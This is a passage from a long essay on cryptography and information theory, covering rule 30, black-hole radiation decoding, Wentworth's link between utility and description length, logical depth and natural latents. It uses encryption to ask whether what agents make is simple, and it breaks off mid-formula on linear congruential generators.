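Simple rules can also produce output with no visible structure when nobody is hiding anything, so that difference does not separate nature from agents. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and his co-authors trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. Under rule 54 they improved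 slowly, picking up more structure as they trained. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and the measured epiplexity was almost zero.

This result shows less about rule 30 than the corresponding theorem proves about pseudorandom generators. The networks were given the starting row, and a short program could have computed the answer exactly by updating 3,072 cells. The networks failed because they had to output the final row directly with limited computation. In another experiment, with rule 54, networks that could write out intermediate rows improved abruptly once they had enough computing power, probably because they had learned to run the rule step by step. A network without the seed of a secure generator has no such easy method.

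Rule 30 comes closer to a cipher when part of the starting row is missing, because the missing cells act like a very short key. Finzi and colleagues ran it for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The computation the network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were trying every possible value.

According to standard quantum mechanics, nature also contains noise that no hidden starting state explains. Someone with a Geiger counter can generate a fair random bit by measuring two successive gaps between clicks and writing 1 if the second is longer and 0 if it is shorter. If each bit uses a new pair of gaps, the resulting string is almost certainly incompressible, even for an observer with unlimited time, and looks exactly like the ciphertext of a one-time pad.

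### Decoding black-hole radiation

Physicists have proposed that black holes hide information much as ciphers with short keys do. A black hole slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation, which most physicists believe carries scrambled information about everything that fell in. The proposal that decoding this radiation might be infeasible came from a paradox about entanglement, a correlation between quantum systems that has no classical equivalent. A particle fully entangled with one system can't be correlated with any other.

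After a black hole has lost about half its entropy, each new particle of radiation should be almost fully entangled with the radiation that came out earlier. But in the usual theory of the region near the horizon, the black hole's boundary, the same particle is almost fully entangled with something just inside. The physicists Almheiri, Marolf, Polchinski and Sully imagined an observer who collects the early radiation, extracts the part entangled with the new particle, and then jumps in to examine its partner inside. She would see a violation of quantum mechanics. They concluded that the horizon of an old black hole must be a region of very high energy, which they called a firewall.

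Harlow and Hayden (2013) replied in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* that the observer might not have time to do the decoding. If the radiation contains n bits, the black hole evaporates in a time roughly proportional to n^(3/2), whereas most operations on n quantum bits, or qubits, take time exponential in n. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) compares a lifetime of about 10⁶⁷ years with a decoding time of about 2^(10⁶⁷) years.

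Harlow and Hayden conjecture that the decoding time is exponential in the entropy of the remaining black hole, but they could not prove it. They showed that a quantum computer able to decode every possible black hole efficiently could also solve every problem in the class SZK. These are problems for which someone can convince a checker of the answer while revealing essentially nothing else, and researchers doubt that quantum computers can solve all of them efficiently. Even if they can't, every black hole that actually exists could still be easy to decode.

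Harlow and Hayden also suggest that observers' limits affect what a physical theory has to contain. On this view, a theory need not treat two quantities as independent facts if no single observer has the time or memory to measure both.

*Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (Brakerski, 2022) makes a connection in the other direction. Brakerski proved that hard-to-decode radiation, suitably defined, can exist if and only if certain kinds of quantum cryptography can. To get such radiation from cryptography, he scrambles one qubit of an entangled pair according to two random bits. These bits are in effect an encryption key, and the qubit looks completely random to anyone who doesn't know them. The radiation consists of this qubit and two commitments, or digital sealed envelopes, that contain the bits. An observer with unlimited computing power can open the envelopes and recover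 the qubit, but one with limited computing power can't.

He designed this state himself, and nothing shows that a real black hole produces one. To conclude from physics that secure cryptography exists, one has to accept four assumptions that Brakerski sets out:

- Black holes behave as accepted theory says, which includes preserving information and having ordinary physics near the horizon.
- Something in nature prevents the observer from completing the firewall experiment.
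- Recovering a single qubit is a fair model of her task.
- At least one kind of black hole defeats every efficient decoder, and the time needed grows faster than any polynomial.

A stronger result holds in an idealised model. *Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model* (Cochran and Mantri, 2026) replaces the black hole's dynamics with a reversible operation on n qubits, drawn at random from all those quantum mechanics allows. An observer can apply this operation and its inverse as often as she likes. One of the n qubits starts entangled with a reference qubit. After the operation, she receives the radiation but not the h qubits that remain in the black hole, and tries to produce a qubit entangled with the reference. If she ignores the radiation, she scores 1/4. If h is at most n/16, she needs a number of uses proportional to 2^h to raise her average score by any fixed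 amount, and a known method comes close to a perfect score with about that many. Each extra qubit left in the black hole therefore doubles her work, as an extra bit of key does in a brute-force search. If she also had the remaining qubits, she could recover the original by applying the inverse once.

The proof doesn't rely on any unproven claim about hard problems, but it requires the observer to choose her method without knowing which operation was drawn. A random operation on many qubits also takes exponentially many steps to build, so no real black hole can perform one.

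### Random-looking states from short circuits

Real dynamics might imitate a random operation in far fewer steps. A pseudorandom unitary, the quantum counterpart of a pseudorandom function, is an operation drawn from an efficient family that no efficient quantum experiment can distinguish from a completely random one. *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (2024) constructs such operations by joining smaller ones.

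These circuits can be very short. Cochran and Mantri describe a result by Schuster and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions and with some spare qubits, the number of layers of gates need only grow as the logarithm of the number of qubits. The construction remains secure even if the observer can run the operation backwards. A weaker kind of imitation, called a unitary design, passes as random only in experiments that use the operation a limited number of times. *Unitary designs in nearly optimal depth* (2025) shows that even designs need a minimum number of layers. With too few, the circuit produces a state that two measurements can distinguish from a random one, because their results match in too many places. This minimum grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm, so it is tiny even for a very large system.

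Particles that interact with their neighbours behave somewhat like layers of gates, so if short circuits can scramble information thoroughly, it's plausible that natural processes do too. This doesn't show that any natural process is pseudorandom. The security of a pseudorandom unitary depends on drawing the circuit at random and keeping its description secret, whereas a physicist may know the laws that govern a black hole. In 2020, Kim, Tang and Preskill argued that outside observers can't efficiently disturb a black hole's interior. They assumed that the black hole's radiation is pseudorandom, but Brakerski notes that nobody knows whether it is.

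### Who keeps the key

In several of these natural cases, extra information would restore what the observer is missing, but it is usually much longer than a key. A 128-bit key stays the same length whether it decrypts a sentence or a terabyte, whereas forecasting the Lorenz system to a given accuracy requires about 1.3 more bits about its starting state for each extra unit of time. For a black hole that has lost half its entropy, the missing part is about as large as the radiation it has emitted.

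The starting row of the cellular automaton rule 30 is a short description of all the rows that follow, but it is a key only if someone keeps it secret and uses it. In 1985 Wolfram proposed a cipher that uses the starting row as its key. Although the cipher's output looks random, Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed in 1991 how to break it for keys of up to about 300 bits.

Cochran and Mantri put the black-hole model to the same use, turning it into a way for a sender to commit to a qubit. She applies the public operation, hands over the part that corresponds to the radiation, and keeps the rest until she wants to reveal the qubit. The operation is unchanged, but now an agent holds the missing part and can use it to reveal what she hid.

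Nature may therefore scramble information as thoroughly as a cipher does, but with a cipher, an agent keeps and uses a key, usually a short one. Agents also produce the efficient radio signal, but they share a code without trying to keep anyone out. Holding a key thus indicates deliberate hiding rather than agents' work in general.

An outsider has to look for this mark in how people act on the contents, because it isn't visible in the object itself. If the owner of an encrypted drive destroys every copy of the key, the bits on the drive don't change. A naval analyst who can't read a coded broadcast may notice that ships change course soon after each one. That isn't proof, since radio static from a thunderstorm can also come shortly before ships turn for harbour. But if the ships turn in different directions after different broadcasts, and the weather doesn't explain the turns, the analyst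 has good evidence that someone on board can read the messages.

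## Whether agent-made structure is simple in the terms of physics

A coded broadcast may give its sender away only when ships begin to turn. Most things that people make are much easier to recognise, because a spoon or a motorway looks more regular than nearly anything in nature. That regularity is one reason to think that agents make the world simpler, and that whatever they produce has a short description in physical terms. The full argument has four premises:

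- The laws of physics are short, and they govern people and everything people build.
- Physical systems have short summaries, which is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis as *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the LessWrong forum, states it.
- An agent with a goal pushes the world out of many possible states into a few, and it takes fewer bits to pick out one state from a few.
- People build things whose behaviour they can foresee, and predictable things tend to be simple.

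An encrypted drive obeys the laws of physics, serves a goal and does what its owner expects, yet its contents look like noise. It is therefore a test case for each of these premises. The premise about goals, which is the most precisely stated, comes first.

### Goals as codes

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post by John Wentworth, turns the premise about goals into a theorem. A utility function u gives every possible state of the world a number, which is higher for states that the agent prefers. Wentworth converts these numbers into probabilities:

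P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. M₂ is a model of a world in which the agent's favourite states are the likely ones. A second model, M₁, describes how the world will actually turn out, given what the agent does. The best code for M₂ spends log₂ 1/P(x | M₂) bits on state x. If the world follows M₁, the average length is

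E₁[log₂ 1/P(X | M₂)] = log₂ Z − α E₁[u(X)],

where E₁ is the average under M₁. The agent's actions don't affect Z or α, so raising expected utility and shortening the average description are the same task. The average length also splits into two parts:

H(X | M₁) + D(M₁ ‖ M₂).

The entropy H measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the relative entropy D measures how far the outcomes are from those the goal favours. (The post prints the two models in the opposite order, as the reviewer Leon Lang noticed.)

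Suppose a builder cares about four possible states of a building plot, and α is 1. Then Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8.

| State of the plot | Utility | Probability under M₂ | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half-built house | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Stacked timber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Burnt timber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |

If she stays at home and the timber is as likely to burn as not, the entropy is 1 bit and the relative entropy is 2 bits, so the average description takes 3 bits. If she finishes the house half the time and otherwise gets halfway, the entropy is 1 bit and the relative entropy is 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5. If she always finishes, they are 0 and 1, for a total of 1. Expected utility rises from 0 to 1.5 to 2 across the three cases as the description gets shorter. Commenters on the post pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used the same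 conversion in his theory of active inference.

Under the theorem, every agent with a goal compresses the world relative to M₂, which comes from the goal. There is no reason to expect a model based on physics to give the same code. The owner of the encrypted drive wants to be the only person who can read her photographs. Any of 2¹²⁸ keys would serve her equally well, so M₂ spreads its probability over 2¹²⁸ matching pairs of key and ciphertext, and each pair gets a code of about 128 bits. That is far shorter than a terabyte, but only because M₂ already contains the photographs and the cipher.

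The theorem covers only the data, but a complete description must also include the model. For example, someone might want a drive to hold one particular string of eight trillion coin tosses because it is the second copy of a one-time pad. With a large enough α, M₂ gives that string a code of almost no bits, but stating M₂ takes eight trillion bits. The theorem also holds for every utility function, including those an observer picks afterwards, such as one that a landslide maximises because it is highest exactly where the boulders came to rest.

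In the comments on Wentworth's post, Sonata Green asked about someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. More holes can be arranged in more ways, so the wall seems to become more complex as the goal is met. Wentworth replied that the code should then give smooth walls even longer descriptions. This is consistent, but it means that a wall with a short description under M₂ needn't look simple to anyone else. The example also shows why the theorem requires the total Z to be finite. If the wall had no maximum size and each hole were worth one unit, Z would be 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is infinite, so the probabilities would not exist. Daniel Kokotajlo had raised this problem too, and Wentworth's solution was to ignore Z and count only differences in description length, so that each extra hole saves one bit.

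Another commenter described an engineer who speeds up an overloaded server. The spare capacity goes to various other tasks, so the contents of the server's memory become more varied. Wentworth answered that the agent compresses the target of the optimisation, here the running time, and not the whole system. With encryption, the owner's target is likewise only part of the system. She wants to control who can read the photographs, and she does so by making the bits on the drive harder to compress.

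### Whether those bits measure anything

The builder's house saves two bits compared with stacked timber, but if she doubled all her utilities, it would save four, even though her preferences would be the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this criticism in general form. The code length is the negative of the utility plus a constant, so counting bits is exactly equivalent to counting utility in whatever units the agent uses. The count therefore can't be used to measure how much an agent has done to the world.

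The saving also doesn't measure physical effort. One of Wentworth's commenters, localdeity, imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten holes. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row both reduce about 17 trillion possible arrangements to one, a saving of 44 bits, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the agent could have used the energy for other goals elsewhere, so a full account has to include the rest of the world. That is reasonable, though it makes the code depend on even more facts about what the agent wants.

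Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure, log₂ 1/p, that avoids the problem of units. Here p is the chance that things would have turned out at least as well by the agent's standards if the agent had done nothing. If a finished house had one chance in a million of appearing anyway, building it would count as about 20 bits. The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it ignores how much better one state is than another.

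*Optimisation Measures* looks for a measure that takes those differences into account. It lists six requirements, such as independence from the units of utility and a score that rises with expected utility. It then proves that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on a fixed scale. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested dropping the requirement that the score be an average over outcomes. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities, measured by relative entropy, that would have achieved an equally good result. It also gives 20 bits for a house that is certain to be finished.

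By Yudkowsky's measure, the encrypted drive holds nearly as many bits of optimisation as its full capacity. Suppose that the drive would otherwise hold n random bits, and the owner wants a string that decrypts to her photographs under some 128-bit key. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2ⁿ possible strings qualify, so she has achieved at least n − 128 bits of optimisation. An outsider with limited computing power can't detect any of it. If she used a one-time pad, every string would decrypt to her photographs under some pad, so the drive alone would score zero. All the optimisation would be in the match between the drive and the pad.

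### What a maker has to foresee

Wolfram suggests guessing whether something is an artifact by whether it looks simple. Some natural objects, such as crystals, bubbles and animal horns, also look simple, but most have irregular and often intricate forms. He attributes the difference to people's need to predict what their artifacts will do, so that they can tell whether the artifacts will serve their purposes. Natural systems don't have to be predictable, and many behave in ways that nobody can work out faster than by following them step by step. Engineers avoid such systems and assemble parts whose behaviour a simple formula can predict, which is why so many machines have rotating parts.

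Someone who encrypts photographs has to be sure that decryption will return each one exactly, but she doesn't need to know what any part of the ciphertext will look like. The encryption process is repetitive. With a 256-bit key, for example, AES puts each block through 14 rounds of much the same few operations. Its designers would have rejected it if they had been able to predict a pattern in the output without the key. Similarly, the author of an obfuscated program predicts its behaviour from the source code, without needing to read the scrambled version.

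Wolfram allows that artifacts can look complex. A short statement of purpose summarises only part of what a system does, and he gives examples of systems that can satisfy a simple constraint only by behaving in fairly complex ways. He also expects advanced technology to behave in more complex ways as people optimise it, even for simple purposes. Ciphers support both points, because "only the key-holder can read this" is a very simple purpose, and an encrypted message must lack visible patterns to serve it. The premise about foresight therefore describes traditional engineering well, but not everything that agents make.

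### The drive as a physical object

A defender of the claim can reply that all this concerns a tiny part of the drive. The encrypted drive is still an orderly object, with a rectangular case and rows of identical memory cells, and its contents add little to a complete physical description.

The numbers support this reply. A one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits. A mole of silicon, about 28 grams, has a thermal entropy of about 19 joules per kelvin at room temperature. Dividing by k_B ln 2 gives 2 × 10²⁴ bits, or about three bits per atom. Entropy can be used to estimate description length because, as Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe*, the average Kolmogorov complexity of a system's exact states is close to its statistical entropy, provided that the conditions it is in have a short description. A record of how every atom in the silicon is moving would be about 250 billion times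 as long as the contents of the drive. If the plain archive compresses to half its size, an outsider loses that saving of 4 × 10¹² bits when the archive is encrypted, which is two parts in a trillion of the whole description.

But the same comparison would make a library equivalent to a warehouse of blank paper. It also doesn't distinguish order made by agents from order that forms without them, since molten silicon loses about 3 × 10²⁴ bits of entropy when it freezes, whether or not it is in a factory. People also don't describe a drive atom by atom. In the discussion of a post about complexity by Scott Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll proposed measuring the complexity of a system's large-scale state, because people can observe only certain features of the system.

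The result depends on the scale of the description. Suppose ten gigabytes of design files describe the drive down to its memory cells. A description at that scale omits thermal motion, and the encrypted contents take a hundred times as many bits as everything else. A customs form that records a black box weighing 50 grams omits the contents too. The reply is right at the scale of atoms and at the scale of the whole box, but the owner bought the drive for its memory cells.

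The orderly case matters to anyone who wants to know whether the drive had a maker. Krakauer (2024) argues in *Exbodiment* that people looking for alien intelligence should prefer objects to signals, because an efficient signal can look like noise and a rare natural event might look like a meaningful signal. He argues that a piano on Mars would settle the matter, and so would a safety pin, an example he credits to Charles Bennett. He quotes Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where making a pin took about eighteen operations, many done by different workers.

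Bennett found similar evidence outside his conference hotel, in the pull-tab of a beer can. He measures complexity by logical depth, roughly the number of steps a computer would plausibly need to produce an object from a concise description. A fossil is deep because it makes sense only as the result of a long evolution, while coin tosses and rows of zeros are shallow. He considers the pull-tab nearly as deep as the civilisation that made the beer, because it is implausible that aluminium would end up on the ground in that shape without a long history. The outline alone is shallow, since a short, fast program could draw it.

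This explains how a pin can look simple, as Wolfram says artifacts do, and still be strong evidence of a maker. It also shows a limit of Krakauer's rule: on Mars, the encrypted drive's casing would reveal that it had makers as surely as a piano would, whatever was on the drive. An object can also be a disguise. In 2006 Russian television showed a hollow artificial rock in Moscow that British agents had used to exchange data, and a former British official later admitted the story was true. The rock was obviously an artifact once someone opened it, but until then it physically concealed a signal.

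### The history of the universe as a description

A more radical defence of the claim appeals to the laws of physics. If a system is deterministic, anyone can specify its present state by giving the rules, the starting state and the number of steps t since then. Only t grows, and writing it down takes about log₂ t bits. As Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the Kolmogorov complexity of such a system can therefore grow only logarithmically, however messy it looks.

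For the universe this is very little. If time passed in steps of the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, some 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps would have passed since the Big Bang, and 203 bits would be enough to write that number. To single out the drive, the description also needs a location. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸³ cubes ten centimetres across, so another 278 bits would specify which one holds the drive. In a deterministic universe with simple laws and a simple beginning, the encrypted drive, the photographs, the key and even a pad filled by tossing coins would all have short descriptions. Most strings have no short program, but only the rare strings that do have one would ever occur in such a universe.

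Standard quantum mechanics makes this much less likely. If radioactive decay is truly random, a terabyte pad made with a Geiger counter adds eight trillion bits to any description of the world that includes the pad. Some physicists hold that every possible result occurs in some branch of a larger, deterministic universe. The universe as a whole would then stay simple, but specifying the branch that contains this pad would still take eight trillion bits.

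Even if the universe is deterministic, this defence makes a landslide or a cloud as simple as a bridge, so it doesn't distinguish the structures agents make from any others. It also requires a program that recomputes the history of the universe. Aaronson notes that complexity grows much faster if the program has to finish quickly, because a fast program can't rerun the whole past and has to contain more of the result.

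Aaronson wanted a measure that would capture a different intuition, that coffee with milk looks most interesting halfway through mixing. He started from Kolmogorov's idea of sophistication. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program for a set in which the object is a typical member. Sophistication is low when the milk and coffee are separate and when they are fully mixed. Aaronson conjectured, without proof, that a version with time limits would be high in between, when the swirls have irregular boundaries.

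The encrypted file of zeros has low sophistication with or without a time limit. With unlimited time, a short program prints the file, so the set can consist of that one file. With limited time, the file is a typical member of the set of all files of its length. An observer with limited time would therefore class it with the fully mixed coffee, although its maker started with a file as orderly as the unmixed coffee.

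### Cipher, key and motive

A more modest reply is that the encrypted file of zeros has a short description that doesn't involve the Big Bang. It takes about 8,256 bits, 256 for the key and about 8,000 for the cipher program, plus a sentence explaining that the file exists because someone wanted privacy. Files can also share parts of their descriptions. If a billion files are encrypted with the same program, each file's share of the program is eight millionths of a bit. Even if a model of human motives took a gigabyte, each file's share would be only eight bits. Most of the rest is the key and the compressed plaintext, which is about as simple as any record of human life can be.

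This is the best argument for calling ciphertext simple, and it is correct about the description's length. But the description covers more than the drive, because a physicist who wants to use it also needs the key, which is somewhere else, perhaps on a card in the owner's pocket.

In Bennett's account of how distant things come to share information, remote parts of a crystal at equilibrium can be linked only through the material between them, and that link carries very little information. The orientation of a crystal with N atoms is defined only to about log N bits, or roughly 79 bits for a mole. Two newspaper dispensers at opposite ends of a city share far more, even though nothing passes between them, because their papers came from the same press. Similarly, a key and a ciphertext are related through the computer that did the encrypting, so an observer who examines only the material around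 the drive won't find the connection.

Bennett also describes what amounts to a one-time pad, though he doesn't call it one. If someone encrypts a logically deep string with coin tosses, the ciphertext and the pad are each almost certainly shallow, but together they are deep. If one drive held the encrypted genome of a fish and another held the pad, neither drive on its own would contain evidence of evolution.

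The encrypted genome stays deep if the key is short. If the ciphertext could be produced quickly, then guessing the key and decrypting would produce the genome quickly too, and the genome's depth rules that out except with very small probability. The drive therefore still contains the evidence of a long history, though no feasible test can find it.

The premise that physical systems have short summaries also holds in part. "An encrypted drive belonging to this woman" covers nearly everything about the drive that affects people without the key. But if she decrypts the photographs and sends them to a newspaper, any pixel may matter on another continent. How much of the drive is relevant far away depends on who has the key and what they do with it.

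### Existence, search and route

People who disagree about whether agent-made things are simple may be answering different questions. They may be asking whether a short description exists, whether a bounded observer could find it, or whether it relies on local physics (the behaviour of the object's own material and surroundings) or only on a model of the agents who made the object. The table gives the answers for five objects, assuming the observer has no key.

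| Object | Does a short description exist? | Can a bounded observer find it? | Where does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Yes | Yes | Local physics |
| Bridge | Yes | Yes | Mechanics for the shape, people for the purpose |
| Ciphertext with a short key | Yes, if the plaintext has one | No, if the cipher is secure | The key and whoever holds it |
| Obfuscated program | Yes, for what it does | Not in general, though anyone can run it | The source code and its author |
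| Hidden message | Yes, if the key is short and the plaintext and cover model are simple | Only the regularities of the cover | Ordinary habits for the cover, a shared key for the message |

A crystal of table salt passes every test of simplicity in the terms of physics. Sodium and chlorine alternate along each edge at intervals of 0.28 nanometres, and the forces between neighbours determine the crystal's overall shape. Listing its defects would make the description longer, but would not require any facts about anyone's intentions.

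A bridge needs more. If a suspension bridge carries a load of w per metre and its main cable has a horizontal tension H, the cable hangs in the curve

y = wx² / 2H,

where y is the height above its lowest point and x is the horizontal distance from that point. An engineer from another planet could discover this by measuring the cable, without knowing what a lorry is. Mechanics can't tell her why the bridge crosses the river here, or why it has two lanes, since those facts depend on towns and vehicles. So the bridge does depend on agents, but enough of its regularity is visible in the steel for an outsider to describe it briefly.

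The shortest program that prints the encrypted zeros contains only a key, a cipher and a number of blocks, so its description is purely mathematical and makes no reference to people or purposes. But ciphertext still depends on agents in practice, because an outsider who wants the key has to get it from a person or a device.

An obfuscated program is more accessible, because its behaviour can be inspected. Someone who knew the physics of the chip could simulate every transistor and get the right output for any input. She would then have a working but very long account of the program in terms of local physics. She would have no general way to recover anything as short as the author's source code, which might be a few lines.

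The hidden message is the hardest case to notice because the outsider's description seems complete. With ciphertext, she knows that eight trillion bits are left over and may wonder where they came from. If the message is perfectly hidden, all that is left over is the usual amount of randomness in how people choose their words.

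## What observers and learned models can know without the key

The owner of an encrypted drive and an outsider can agree on its weight, its price and the number of bits it holds, but only the owner can tell what the photographs stored on it show. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will arrive at the same summaries of the world. Its most precise version includes a theorem giving conditions under which they must, so it should be possible to check whether encryption is a counterexample.

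### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable.

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
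- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. In the approximate version, each of these entropies is at most some small number of bits ε.

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias approximately meets the redundancy condition. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the last 500 rolls from the first 500, so the bias also meets the mediation condition. Temperature plays the same role for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium.

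The theorem concerns two observers who assign the same probabilities to everything they might see in X₁ and X₂ but may explain it differently. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one observer explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and the other uses a large neural network. Each has some latent that satisfies mediation. The theorem states that the first observer can be sure her latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

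In the exact case, the "if" part is proved as follows. Her latent can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given his latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed copies of her latent are independent too. But the copies are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself must be constant, so her latent is fixed once his is known. For the "only if" part, he can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. Her latent must be a function of his in both cases, so it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

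The result tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), and repeats this with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

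Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observable determines the same quantity with certainty and the two are independent given that quantity.

### Ciphertext and key as two parts of one system

Let X₁ be the ciphertext of a one-time pad and X₂ the key, and suppose the message is a single fair coin toss. Neither part alone reduces the uncertainty about the message, so the message fails the redundancy condition as badly as possible. It also fails the mediation condition. The ciphertext and key are independent, but anyone who learns that the message is 0 knows that they must be equal. Knowing the message therefore makes the two parts dependent, whereas knowing a natural latent would remove any dependence between them.

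Researchers distinguish redundant information, which each of several sources carries alone, from synergistic information, which the sources carry only together. Wentworth looks for natural abstractions in redundant information. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is purely synergistic, because the ciphertext and the key reveal it only together. According to Erik and colleagues, Wentworth doesn't find such decompositions useful for his purposes because they deal with small systems, and he is interested in information that very many parts share.

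The result is different with a short key. Let X₁ be the encrypted drive and X₂ the card on which the owner has written the key. The photographs still fail the redundancy condition, because the card carries no information about them. But the key meets both conditions. The key is on the card, the contents of a drive this size determine it, and someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the drive from the card. The key meets the conditions only because they use Shannon entropy, which ignores how long a computation takes, even though no computationally bounded observer could get the key from the drive.

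The plaintext does become a natural latent if the second part of the world shows what someone did after reading it. Suppose an admiral broadcasts one of four equally likely courses in code, and his ships follow it. A key-holder can learn the course from either the broadcast or the ships' movements, and the course is all that connects the two. They look unrelated to an outsider. After each broadcast, the key-holder knows the course, while the outsider still gives each of the four a probability of 1/4 and so lacks two bits of information.

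The theorem requires the observers to make the same predictions, which means they would offer roughly the same odds on any bet about the observables. Here the key-holder could win every bet against the outsider, so the theorem doesn't apply, and encryption doesn't refute it.

A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem still covers any parts of the world on which both make the same predictions. This is correct, but the theorem doesn't cover whatever one side can read and the other can't, which limits how far natural latents can help translate between human concepts and an AI system's.

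Even where both sides do agree, the theorem guarantees only that a function relating their models exists, not that anyone can compute it in practice. Suppose that a random 256-bit serial number appears on both halves of a torn certificate. The number is a natural latent. One observer's model might store it directly, while another's stores f(number), where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. The number is then a function of what the second model stores, as the theorem guarantees, but nobody could compute that function in a reasonable time.

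### Whether "ciphertext" and "key" are shared concepts

Outsiders may share the concept of an encrypted message even if they can't share the concepts inside it. If we divide a large company's encrypted files and the records of who opens them into two halves, an observer without any keys can learn from either half that the contents look like coin tosses, that the files have a certain kind of header, and that people with the right password can use them while others can't. Once the observer knows these facts, one half reveals little more about the other. The facts therefore approximately meet both conditions, much as the bias of a die does.

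By this argument, "ciphertext", "key" and "secret" are good candidates for natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, as these would be. They also expect most everyday concepts to need more complicated structures built from several latents, so the argument is only a sketch.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that concepts depend on an observer's goals and limitations as well as on its senses. In the post's example, a player can turn the pixels of a six-by-six grid black or white. A player who scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white will find the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" useful. One who scores by making the rim white and the centre black will instead divide the grid into rim and centre. A player with plenty of memory may need neither pair of concepts, because it can store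 a separate instruction for every pixel.

An agent might never form the concept "secret" if it had no rivals and no need to deal with people who have them. An observer with unlimited computing power would have little use for the distinction between plaintext and text encrypted with a short key, since it could read both.

A reply in the comments accepts that narrow or weak systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. It predicts that systems with general abilities will converge in a shared environment even if their goals differ, and says that the hypothesis would be weakened if they didn't. Its example is infrared light, which people can't see but which became a useful concept as their abilities grew. The reply is plausible for "key" and "secret", because even a system that only schedules deliveries will come across passwords, locked doors and clients who won't disclose their stock.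 The infrared comparison fails for the contents of a message, because better instruments can detect infrared light but can't reveal a securely encrypted photograph without the key.

### Rules that no efficient learner can learn

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that, if standard cryptography is secure, an outsider cannot in general learn to decrypt from examples, even though decryption can follow a fairly simple rule. In their setting, a learner receives random inputs, each labelled with the rule's answer, and has to predict the answers for new inputs. The learner may express what it has learned in any form that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

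Kearns and Valiant showed that, if problems such as breaking the RSA cipher are hard, then for each of three classes of rules, every efficient learner will fail to do noticeably better than guessing on at least one rule in the class. The classes are Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read their input once with limited memory) and threshold circuits a few layers deep, which are a simple kind of neural network.

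In a toy version of RSA, the public key consists of a product of two primes, such as 33 = 3 × 11, and an exponent, such as 3. Anyone can encrypt 5 by computing 5³ = 125 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. The private key is another exponent, here 7. Dividing 26⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original number.

Each of the learner's examples lists the remainders of the first, second and fourth powers of a ciphertext, and its label states whether the plaintext is odd. For the ciphertext 26, these remainders are 26, 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption only requires multiplying them:

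26 × 16 × 25 = 10,400 = 315 × 33 + 5.

With a real 2,048-bit key, there are about 2,000 powers, and the private key specifies which to multiply. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can multiply those powers and compute whether the result is odd.

An eavesdropper can make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting plaintexts of her choice with the RSA public key and labelling each ciphertext by whether its plaintext is odd or even. Cryptographers have proved that if she could predict these labels for new ciphertexts noticeably better than chance, she could recover whole messages. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can make such predictions, however many examples she collects.

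The theorem on pseudorandom generators shows that an efficient observer finds almost no structure in a secure generator's output. Kearns and Valiant showed that a learner who is also given the right answers for past cases still can't learn the rule, but their result concerns the hardest rules in each class. Most formulas that people want a machine to learn don't have a cipher hidden in them and may be easy to learn.

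### Transformers and weak generators

Many programs use random number generators that were never meant to be secure, and these leave more for a learner to find. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m,

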